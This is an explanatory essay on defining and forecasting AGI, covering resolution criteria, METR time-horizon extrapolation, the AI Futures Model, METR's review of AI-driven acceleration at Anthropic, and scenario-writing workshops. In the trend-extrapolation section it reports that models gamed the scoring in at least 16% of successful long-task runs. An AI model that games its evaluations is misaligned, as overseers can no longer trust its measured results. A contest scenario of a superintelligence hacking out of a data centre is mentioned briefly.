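Forecasters who want to settle a question later need a criterion more exact than "human-level". Metaculus, a website where people forecast the answers to public questions, has two questions about AGI, and each requires a single system to pass four tests. The easier one requires a fairly lenient conversation test, a set of language puzzles, a school mathematics exam and an old Atari game. The harder one requires a two-hour conversation test with judges who try to expose the system as a machine, a broad exam, difficult programming problems and the assembly of a model car (the Ferrari in Steinhardt's forecast). In July 2026 the site's forecasters expected the first in August 2028 and the second in October 2032. Anyone can check such tests, but Sarma and colleagues warn that a checkable target has to be narrower than what most people mean by AGI, which probably makes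 its date earlier. Somebody also has to run the tests, and a company could automate most office work without ever trying the Atari game.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, defines an automated coder by what a company would prefer instead of by a list of tests. The automated coder has arrived when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This definition takes cost and reliability into account without listing them, since a company would consider both. But it is easier to meet than it may seem. Suppose that programmers and AI together produce 100 units of useful software a month, programmers alone produce 20 and AI alone produces 25. The company would choose to keep the AI, so the definition is met, even though losing the programmers would cut output by three-quarters.

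The project's next milestone applies the idea to research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a superhuman AI researcher exists when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. No company will ever face either choice, so an outsider has to guess what it would do, or ask managers who have a stake in the answer.

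The project uses "AGI" for a third milestone, top-expert-dominating AI. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues described it as "at least as good as" top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In November Lifland and colleagues wrote "better than" and left out the word "cognitive", though they also described it as the automation of all white-collar work. The project probably means the same thing each time, but a judge settling a bet by the wording would have trouble deciding whether AI that can't do physical work, such as laying bricks, qualifies.

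Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, proposed including a length of time in the definition. In *Clarifying and Predicting AGI* (2023), he calls a system a "*t*-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts get time *t* for each task. A one-hour AGI would beat them when they had an hour per task, and a one-month AGI when they had a month. This suits a scenario well because each value of *t* can have its own arrival date. The measure is stricter than METR's 50% time horizon, which mostly covers software tasks, so a 16-hour horizon does not make a model a 16-hour AGI.

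Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors instead give a score. Sarma and colleagues explain that it compares AI with a well-educated adult in ten areas of thinking, including reasoning, memory and perception, using psychologists' tests for people. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. The scores for each area show where a system is weak, but the total does not, and neither would a single yes or no. If the ten areas count equally, a system with full marks in nine and none in long-term memory scores 90%, even though it could not work as an accountant without forgetting every client overnight.

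The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, counts AI as AGI only if it is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median expert's date as 2050, if AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert put the chance of AGI arriving before 2100 at 80%, so the unconditional probability of AGI by 2050 is nearer 40% than 50%.

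| Milestone | What the AI must do | Compared with | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, easier question | Pass four tests, all on a computer | Fixed pass marks | Test results |
| Metaculus, harder question | Pass four tests, one of them physical | Fixed pass marks | Test results |
| Automated coder | Programming at an AI company | The company's human programmers | What the company would choose |
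| Superhuman AI researcher | AI research | The world's best researchers, without AI | What the company would choose |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Top human experts | A judgement across many fields |
| Ngo's *t*-AGI | Most cognitive tasks | Most experts, given time *t* | A contest against experts |
| Hendrycks's score | Ten areas of thinking | A well-educated adult | Adapted psychological tests |
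| Forecasting Research Institute's AGI | Every mainly non-physical occupation | The 90th-percentile professional | Most of the panel agreeing |

The last column matters more than people expect. The institute's panellists forecast whether most of them will one day agree that AGI exists, which is a forecast about a group's opinion. A similar question caused confusion when *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, drew objections because the accompanying report said experts saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The experts had actually forecast what share of the panel would say that events most closely matched the rapid scenario. A forecaster who thought rapid progress almost impossible could still answer 23% if he expected about a quarter of his colleagues to choose that scenario. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the institute has since changed the wording in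 its report to match the question.

Definitions don't explain every difference between forecasts. Lifland and colleagues give top-expert-dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, more than twenty years earlier than the institute's median expert expects AGI, even though their definition compares AI with more skilled people. The institute's "every" is stricter than their "virtually all", but that one word is unlikely to explain a gap of two decades. The two groups mostly disagree about how fast AI will improve, and a shared definition would make that easier to see.

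### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 a real case tested how well such definitions work. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article, reports that OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the model might mark the start of the AGI era. Much of the argument concerned ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts an AI system into unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which people can solve, without telling it the rules.

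*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), published by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports two scores for Astra. It scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test) and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what information the model has available at each step. If someone had defined AGI in advance as 90% on ARC-AGI-3 without specifying a harness, the second score would have met the definition and the first would not.

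The score from the standard harness is better for comparing models, because each gets the same help. The other score is better for finding out what a customer could do with the whole product. People use notes, calendars and calculators without having it counted against them, which is one answer to the objection that clever software around a model isn't intelligence in the model. Either set-up can be used, as long as the criterion specifies which one counts before anyone sees the scores.

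That would still not have settled the argument. The ARC Prize Foundation said it was not claiming Astra was AGI, even with a score of 99.9%. A system that failed these puzzles would lack something most people have, so the test is useful for ruling AGI out. Passing shows much less, because being good at unfamiliar games does not show that a system can do a job such as accounting.

### A resolution criterion for "AGI in 2027"

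As these cases suggest, the prediction "AGI in 2027" is ambiguous on its own. A fifth of the Cybernews respondents would call it late, while someone going by the AI Impacts occupation question would call it about 70 years early. A resolution criterion, a written rule for later judging whether a forecast was true or false, removes the ambiguity. The draft below is an illustration, and another writer could reasonably choose different thresholds.

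> The answer is yes if an AI system that its developer finished by 31 December 2027 passes this test by 30 June 2028. A testing organisation, which the question names in advance and which has no financial ties to AI developers, runs the test. It draws 30 occupations at random from a public list of those that people do mainly at a computer, and collects ten recent, unpublished assignments from each. Every assignment takes a professional one to five working days. The developer may supply any software with the model, but must hand everything over before the draw and may not change it afterwards. Nobody helps the system once it has its instructions. Professionals with at least five years' experience do the same assignments without AI. Specialists who don't know who did the work then decide whether a client could use it without corrections. The system must succeed in at least 80% of the 300 assignments,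 and at least as often as the professionals. It must also succeed in at least six of the ten assignments in at least 27 of the 30 occupations. Its computing, including failed attempts, must cost no more than the professionals' pay. If no system passes and any of five named developers has withheld its best one, the question is void.

The reliability rule allows three weak occupations because chance has a large effect on small samples. A system with a true success rate of 80% in every occupation would get at least six out of ten in any one occupation 96.7% of the time, but it would do so in all 30 occupations only 37% of the time (0.967 to the power of 30). If the rule requires 27 occupations instead of all 30, the system meets that part of the test 98% of the time.

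The wording of the specialists' task also matters. If they had to pick the better of two pieces of work, a system exactly as good as the professionals would win about half the time, so an 80% threshold would require a system far above human level. Banning AI for the comparison group also keeps the standard at human level. Most professionals will probably use AI all day by 2027, so without the ban the test would compare the system with people using AI.

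A test like this costs $540,000, not including the specialists' pay, if its 300 assignments take an average of three days each at $600 a day. Though small for an AI company, that sum is large for a forecasting website, which helps explain why most published criteria rely on existing benchmarks.

Two borderline cases show how the draft would work. In the first, a system succeeds in 84% of assignments with its developer's own software and in 61% with neutral software, much like Astra on ARC-AGI-3. If it meets the other conditions, the answer is yes, because the criterion applies to the whole product. Someone who thinks of AGI as a property of the model alone would object, but she could have read the rule beforehand and declined the bet. The developer can't cheat by writing special instructions for the 30 occupations, because the judge draws the occupations after the developer hands over the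 system. The developer could prepare for every occupation on the public list, but a company that did that well would have built something close to what the question is about.

In the second case, a company finishes a system in October 2027 that does nearly all of the company's AI research. The company keeps the system secret, has never tried it on legal or accounting work, and refuses to submit it. No other system passes, so the question is void, even though the most important event in the scenario may have happened. Loosening the criterion to include this system would be a mistake, because nobody would know whether it could do anything except AI research. A better solution is to add a second question about AI research alone, using the AI Futures Project's definition, and to choose a judge with the kind of internal access that METR had at Anthropic.

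## Putting numbers on the path and the date

A resolution criterion defines what would count as AGI but doesn't give a date. To date a milestone, forecasters usually build a model from up to four parts. The inputs are the resources companies put into AI progress, chiefly compute and researchers. The trend is a measured quantity that has been rising, such as the time horizon. The threshold is the value of that quantity at which the milestone arrives. Feedback is the speedup from AI doing AI research. The simplest models use only a trend and a threshold, and anyone can work one out on paper. They deserve some care because the elaborate models share most of their weaknesses.

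### Extending one trend

Most forecasters start with METR's time horizons because scores on ordinary tests don't form a long trend. Models soon get nearly everything right on a test, and scores on its harder replacement aren't comparable. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR got around this by combining three sets of tasks and using the time a person needs as a common scale of difficulty. The tasks range from software steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds to research problems on which most experts make some progress in eight hours.

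Suppose the best model of May 2026 has an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. (According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR thought 3 to 4 hours likely for the best models inside AI companies early that year.) Suppose also that the milestone arrives when the horizon reaches one work-year, or 2,000 hours. The horizon must then grow 645-fold, which takes about 9.3 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, the milestone arrives 37 months later, in mid-2029. At seven months per doubling, METR's original estimate of the long-run pace, it arrives after 65 months, in late 2031.

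The table repeats the calculation for other thresholds, counting from the middle of May 2026.

| Threshold at 80% success | Doublings needed | Four months each | Seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 5.8 | April 2028 | September 2029 |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | June 2029 | October 2031 |
| Three work-years (6,000 hours) | 10.9 | January 2030 | September 2032 |
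| A hundred work-years (200,000 hours) | 16.0 | September 2031 | September 2035 |

Large disagreements about the threshold lead to fairly small ones about the date. A threshold of three years instead of one adds only about six months at the faster pace. The doubling time matters more, because the calculation multiplies any error in it by the number of doublings. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues changed both numbers. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut his threshold for an automated coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In the simple model, the shorter doubling time brings the date for a one-year threshold forward by 14 months, and lowering the threshold from three years to one brings the date forward by about six.

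The starting point is uncertain too. Metavert gives METR's 80% horizon for the best public models of early 2026 as about an hour and a half, with a range from 50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes. That range spans 1.7 doublings, or nearly seven months of progress. The 50% horizon of the same models was about 12 hours, eight times as long, so confusing the two success rates throws a forecast off by a year. METR also reviewed successful runs on tasks of more than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate because the models had gamed the scoring.

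Running the calculation backwards can also show whether a scenario is internally consistent. In the 2032 example, AI systems finish several-week software projects before the end of 2029. If "several weeks" means 120 hours at 80% success, the horizon has to double 5.3 times in 43 months, or about once every eight months. That is slower than the rate in either column of the table. The writer may have good reasons for assuming a slower rate, such as a shortage of chips, but she has to give them.

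The formula doesn't include inputs, but the trend comes from years in which companies kept buying more chips and hiring more people, and it will probably slow if they stop. For example, if doublings take four months until the end of 2028 and eight months after that, the one-year threshold moves from June to December 2029. The delay is this short only because most of the doublings have already happened by then, and a slowdown in 2027 would cause a much longer one.

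The hardest question is whether a time horizon of any length would amount to AGI. Second Thoughts complained in May 2025 that people had read METR's study as confirming AGI within five years, when it showed little about AGI except some evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. A system could complete programming tasks that take a person a year, given clear instructions and automatic scoring, and still be useless for deciding which product to build.

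### Trends that speed up

The table assumes that every doubling takes the same time. If instead the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the 9.3 doublings take 25 months rather than 37, and the date moves to June 2028.

The doubling times on this curve are 4 months, 3.6, 3.24 and so on, and infinitely many of them add up to only 40 months. The curve therefore reaches an infinite horizon by September 2029, passing every threshold anyone could choose. The starting point also makes little difference. If the horizon started at one second instead of 3.1 hours, it would still reach a work-year in 36 months, only 11 months later.

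The timelines model published with *AI 2027* gave substantial weight to a curve of this kind, and that choice drew the model's best-known criticism. In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal argued that the curve had little evidence or theory behind it and pushed the forecast towards an early date almost regardless of the data. Titotal also noticed that a graph the *AI 2027* team had shared publicly did not show the curve the model used, and the team acknowledged the error. On the larger point, the team replied that growth has to speed up at some stage, because an AI that can do any task a person can, however long, has an infinite horizon, which steady doubling would never reach.

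The reply supports some acceleration eventually, but it does not show that acceleration has begun or that 10% per doubling is the right amount, and the date depends on both. By August 2026 the team itself listed this problem among the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) says that people disagree strongly about how much the trend will speed up, which can lead to vastly different predictions, and that it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder.

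### The AI Futures Model

By then the team had replaced the original with the AI Futures Model, which includes the inputs and the feedback. Simplified, it works like this:

1. It projects how much compute and how many researchers the leading company will have.
2. It combines training compute and better software into one quantity, effective compute. A company that doubles its training compute, and also finds methods that need half as much compute for the same result, has four times the effective compute.
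3. The forecaster sets the effective compute that an automated coder needs. The original version took this from time horizons, by asking how much effective compute a model would need to reach the chosen horizon.
4. As effective compute approaches that level, AI does more of the programming. This speeds up the improvement of software, which raises effective compute further.
5. Research also takes "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. AI gets better at this too, and the superhuman AI researcher arrives when it has both skills.
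6. The model runs many times, each time with different values from the forecaster's ranges, and the spread of results gives the probabilities.

In August the team added a delay between steps 4 and 2, because a company has to train a new model before it benefits from better software. This made very fast takeoffs less likely.

The team also added two alternatives to time horizons for step 3. It prefers programming uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1x means no speedup, so the team extrapolates the uplift minus one. A simplified version needs three numbers, for which Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x in August 2026, a doubling time of five months for the part above one, and an uplift of 20x when the automated coder arrives. The part above one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated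 coder arrives in May 2028.

The threshold matters little here, since raising it from 20x to 32x adds less than four months. Today's uplift matters much more, and nobody knows it well. Lifland and colleagues cite a METR study that found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An April survey of Anthropic staff averaged 4x. With the other two numbers unchanged, the date is May 2029 for an uplift of 1.2x and September 2027 for 4x.

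Staff surveys also supplied much of the evidence for the doubling time. Reported uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the part above 1x doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because Anthropic's newest model at the time, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually good for its date, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again in deference to colleagues. They argue that staff who always exaggerate by the same amount would not distort the growth rate much. This is reasonable, but staff can become more enthusiastic, and exaggerate more, as their company's models improve. METR (2026) had already warned in May that an Anthropic staff survey was weak evidence, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because earlier research had shown that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get.

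The other alternative is revenue, which measures what customers will pay for instead of what a test contains. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that Anthropic's annualised revenue had kept growing tenfold a year into the $10 billion range. But revenue also rises when a company finds more customers for the same product, and the size of the economy limits how far it can grow. Three more years of tenfold growth from $10 billion would bring it to $10 trillion, about a third of the American economy.

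The three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder, which the team found somewhat encouraging. This agreement would be more encouraging if the methods were independent, but they differ only in step 3, and the same few people choose the numbers. The forecasters weight the methods and then adjust the result by judgement. Their forecasts for the automated coder, which assume that companies go as fast as they technically can, changed as follows during 2026.

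| Forecaster | Median before April | Median in April | Median in August | 10% to 90% range in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |
| Halstead | Not given | Not given | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |

Lifland's range covers more than 43 years. Three people who share a model and talk to each other all the time still had medians more than two years apart.

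### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

None of these forecasters could see how much AI was speeding up research inside a leading company. METR's report of 5 November 2026 was the first serious attempt by outsiders to measure it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) dates the investigation to 12 August to 29 October. Four METR researchers examined training and staffing data, compute, staff surveys and test results for Anthropic's unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

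Their central estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, an index of benchmark scores. It rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including unreleased models raised this estimate, since Anthropic had recently published a figure of 1.7 that left out the newest of them.

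METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Rodriguez explains part of the reasoning in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). New hires, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but would not explain why it lasted. The acceleration also began around when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. In informal polls, staff said they were about 12 times as productive with the best internal model as without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence because the polls took little effort to answer and faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same factor.

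The case for 80% rests mostly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, as it had the right to do with any non-public information. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defending the redactions. He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. Mother Jones adds that one of the report's co-authors received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR doesn't take payment from AI companies, but it depends on their cooperation.

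The part that outsiders can check can be interpreted in several ways. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4x when other companies' models are included. Anthropic may partly have been catching up. METR itself pointed out that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

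The philosopher Toby Ord also gets 1.4x, but by setting aside a one-off jump at Mythos. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs tend to bring one. Without the jump, the rest of the line is less steep. On the forum LessWrong, *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's graph and finds that a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before fits the data quite well. METR's analysis is evidence against a jump with no change in slope, but one company's models provide too few data points to distinguish a jump from a steeper slope with much confidence.

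According to Rodriguez, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the graph was not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its reasoning that Anthropic had left visible. Shlegeris may be right, but readers can't verify this. More usefully, the economist Karthik Tadepalli tested the result against public data. He expected to cast doubt on it but ended up convinced.

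Later in November, however, OpenAI published richer data about itself than METR had been able to publish about Anthropic. Mother Jones reports that on a measure similar to METR's, OpenAI found only a small increase in the pace of its models' progress, although many of its employees were using tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI a day. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. This is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because a company can also spend more on experiments, data and staff.

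Whether the figure is just above or just below two matters for Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold at roughly two years of progress in one, if AI is plausibly the cause. The company's August risk report put the speed-up at less than a factor of two, but METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed the threshold, based partly on what it expects from its next models.

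### From twice as fast to 2027

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a twofold speedup implies a far larger effect on researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the unredacted report.

Cotra's argument starts from effective compute, which grows through training compute and better software. METR found that growth in training compute had not sped up, so the whole speedup must come from software. If software normally contributes half of all progress, it has to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). If it contributes two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. She uses a range of two to three to allow for doubt about how much of the speedup is due to AI.

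Better software depends on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so that the rate of improvement is proportional to the square root of each. Making software improve two to three times as fast, with no extra compute for experiments, then takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easiest ideas sooner, so she settles on a labour uplift of roughly 10x. This is close to the 12x that Anthropic's staff reported, but METR has little trust in those polls, so the agreement is weak support. If experiments matter more than she assumes, the required uplift is larger, and it is harder to believe that AI caused the acceleration.

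If better models keep speeding up the work on their successors, the acceleration compounds. Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts on 10 November, five days after the report. Lifland and colleagues took METR's figures to mean that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. (Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's 1.9x gives the same number.) This put reality five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model-based distributions, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup of at least 1.7x by November 2026. Kokotajlo had previously put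 even odds on a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Now everyone on the team expected one in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed development much.

The new forecasts draw on several methods, which disagree by more than a year.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7x acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
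| Extrapolation of uplift gained per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolation of Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Exponential extrapolation of uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| A toy model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |

The first row shows how a surprising measurement can change a model's forecast. The forecasters kept the model and its ranges, discarded every run that did not match METR's estimate, and looked at when the milestone arrived in the rest. In most of these runs, AI had unusually good research taste by September 2026, about that of a median human researcher, so the milestone followed within months. When the forecasters also required a 1.2x acceleration in May 2026, the milestone came later because growth between May and November was less steep.

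Filtering of this kind works well if the model is sound and the measurement is right. But when the model gave a reported result a probability under 4%, either the model or the measurement may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong in their model but reached no strong conclusions, and they warned that they had written quickly and might have made errors. If Ord's 1.4x is closer to the truth and AI's share is still 80%, the acceleration due to AI is only about 1.3x.

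The other rows are less independent than they look. The straight-line methods should be too slow because they leave out further feedback, but several use Anthropic's own figures. One extrapolates from what the staff report, and another from automation levels that Anthropic's models helped to rate. If the company is unusual, or measures itself generously, most of the table is wrong in the same direction.

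### Shorter tasks at OpenAI and Google

The technologist Ramez Naam thinks the forecasters have been extrapolating the wrong thing. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he uses data that OpenAI and Google published in autumn 2026 on how often AI succeeds at tasks their staff give it. At 80% success, he finds a horizon of about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allowed for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools. Horizons estimated from benchmark indices are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, and the horizon in the original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too long.

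Some of the gap comes from whose working time is measured. METR times people who are generally skilled, and a specialist who knows the code may finish up to ten times sooner. A forecaster who switches to Naam's figures therefore has to reconsider the threshold as well. Growing from 16 minutes in October 2026 to 2,000 hours takes 12.9 doublings, which at four months each gives January 2031, about a year and a half later than the original example. But if 2,000 hours on METR's scale is only 200 hours for a specialist, 9.6 doublings are enough and the date is December 2029, only about six months later than the original example.

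Even a hundredfold error amounts to fewer than seven doublings, as Naam acknowledges. His stronger claim is that from June to October, OpenAI's horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart implied, so the gap widened. If that continues, a doubling every four months is too fast for real work, and the first column of dates in the opening table is far too early. June to October is a short period, though, and staff may hand over harder tasks as models improve, which would hide some of the progress.

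Naam's numbers and METR's can both be right because they measure different things. A model that completes only short tasks reliably can still save a researcher a lot of time if she can check its work quickly and try again when it fails, since that kind of work doesn't require an 80% success rate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that the acceleration came mainly from AI assisting people, who remained in control of the research. One researcher told METR that Anthropic had found promising directions because people could give Claude ten ideas and see which ones worked.

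But a superhuman AI researcher has to work without those people. To predict 2027 from METR's report, the forecasters have to assume that AI that helps this much will soon work alone. OpenAI's and Google's data are the best evidence so far that this may take longer, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role at Anthropic. Naam complains that Anthropic has not published success rates on real tasks in as much detail as OpenAI, so outsiders can't yet compare the two companies on the measure that matters most for the date.

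## Writing one scenario step by step and testing it

A quantitative model can predict when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive, but it leaves out how people respond. A rival government might steal the system, the president might find out late, or the company might tell nobody. To cover such events, forecasters write them down in order and look for inconsistencies in the story.

### How the team wrote *AI 2027*

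Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time. They began with the months up to mid-2025, used the result as the starting point for the next period, and continued until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started over. They write that they weren't trying to reach any particular ending.

In Jasmine Sun's 2025 interview, *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo said that when the story reached the strangest parts of 2027, the team stopped writing and played war games to see what people in the relevant roles might do. They considered turning one of the games directly into the scenario, but instead wrote their own and borrowed ideas from the games. The draft that became *AI 2027* dates from December 2024, and more than 100 people commented on it at the end of that month. The team spent the next couple of months dealing with the comments while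 Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

Throwing away a complete draft wastes a lot of work, but later periods often show what is wrong with earlier ones. In the 2032 example, the company keeps 60,000 of its 100,000 copies for its own research, and customers use the other 40,000. Each copy works four times as fast as a person and never stops, so 40,000 copies do the work of 672,000 people on a 40-hour week (40,000 × 4 × 168/40). By 2034, the number of American accountants has fallen by a fifth. If the country had 1.5 million accountants in 2032, the copies have replaced 300,000 of them, which takes nearly half of the copies that customers use. The writer probably won't notice this until she gets to 2034, and she then has to go back and add copies or explain why accountancy firms get so many.

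The team supported the story with separate studies of compute, timelines, takeoff and the goals AI systems might have. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, the forecasting company FutureSearch contributed independent forecasts on timelines, takeoff and revenue. The team did no such study of politics. It asked people at Washington think tanks and in Congress what they expected, then picked a best guess. An earlier draft had California passing the AI safety bill SB 1047, which didn't happen. The published version has Vice President Vance winning the 2028 election, though Kokotajlo told Sun that the team was very unsure about this and that readers shouldn't make much of it. In the story, a guess about an election looks as reliable as an estimate that took months of research, so the writer needs footnotes to show which is which.

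Kokotajlo and colleagues first finished the ending in which the companies race ahead, then wrote a more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises and revised it several times. The two endings deserve different amounts of trust as predictions, because the team reached the first by asking what would happen and the second by looking for a way things could go well. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls the second "a hail mary pass" that shows a good outcome is possible in theory.

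In Sun's interview, Kokotajlo estimated at one point that all this work took five people more than half a year, and at another that it took them a whole year. That is 30 to 60 months of one person's time, compared with about one month for *What 2026 looks like*. Few people have matched that effort. The team held a contest for alternative scenarios and got about 15 entries, most of them poor. In one, life was normal until a superintelligence suddenly hacked its way out of a data centre, and in another a speech by the Pope led to global governance. Kokotajlo marked both down as implausible. He suggests that people who accept part of *AI 2027* could save effort by keeping the story up to the point where they disagree and writing their own continuation.

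### Versions that fit into a day

Most people can write a short scenario in an afternoon. *Scenario Forecasting Workshop* describes an event that Eli Lifland and others ran in 2024. Each participant wrote a scenario in five stages, from the present to superintelligence. They then reviewed, discussed and revised the scenarios in groups of three.

To guide the discussion, the organisers asked each reviewer what their median date for superintelligence would be if someone else's scenario had come true up to a given stage. The invented answers below show why this is useful. The writer expects superintelligence in 2033, and the reviewer, before any of the scenario has come true, expects it in 2050.

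| How much of the writer's story has come true | Reviewer's median for superintelligence |
|---|---|
| None of it | 2050 |
| Stage 1: AI finishes week-long software projects in 2027 | 2048 |
| Stage 2: AI does most of one company's AI research in 2029 | 2036 |
| Stage 3: that research runs five times as fast in 2030 | 2035 |
| Stage 4: AI does most office jobs in 2032 | 2034 |

The reviewer's date moves by 12 years at stage 2 and by only a year or two at every other stage. So the two people disagree mainly about whether AI will take over AI research by 2029, and they can stop arguing about what would follow.

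The reviewer's answers also limit how likely she can consistently think the story is. Suppose she currently gives superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. Her median would be 2036 if the story came true up to stage 2, so she would then raise that chance to 50%. This means she can't give the story up to that point more than a 20% chance, because anything higher, multiplied by 50%, would exceed 10%.

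Nearly all of the 23 people who filled in the feedback survey thought the workshop was a good use of their time, and they generally got more from the writing than from the discussion. Lifland thought the workshop was valuable mainly because it got people to do something they had already wanted to do. However, the survey measured satisfaction, which doesn't show whether the exercise improved anyone's forecasting.

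Romeo Dean, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and one other person later ran a variant for a student group. The students read and discussed for two hours, then spent four hours switching between silent writing and small-group discussion. The organizers left out the students' questions about each other's scenarios and thought this improved the event. They also had the students forecast scores on seven benchmarks, but decided afterwards that three would have been enough.

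A still simpler version, for a conference in late 2024, has two stages. The template, *[Your name]’s AGI scenario*, allows 35 minutes for the run-up to the first AGI and 40 for what happens afterwards, and advises organisers to allow longer if they can. Its suggested questions for the first stage include who builds the AGI, how far behind the others are, who finds out about it and whether anybody steals it. Those for the second include how much faster AI research goes, when the public gets access and how the story ends.

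The template calls for the writer's best guess and rules out writing to entertain or to prove a point. Writers need this instruction. Kokotajlo told Sun that at an earlier workshop many participants wrote ordinary fiction, such as a day in the life of someone in 2035, while he and others wrote dated events. A writer can describe such a day vividly without explaining how the world got there.

Writers can also use dates to compare their stories. In Kokotajlo's workshops, people write for three hours, then read each other's work for an hour. At one workshop, the organisers taped the printed scenarios to a wall in order from fastest to slowest. Two writers can then look for the first point at which their stories differ. They might agree about the next three years, but after that one expects an intelligence explosion and the other a gradual change in the economy, so they know when they will find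 out who was right.

### Asking what happens next

Writing a scenario can also test a proposal. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends that anyone proposing an AI policy try to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing and the limits it faces.

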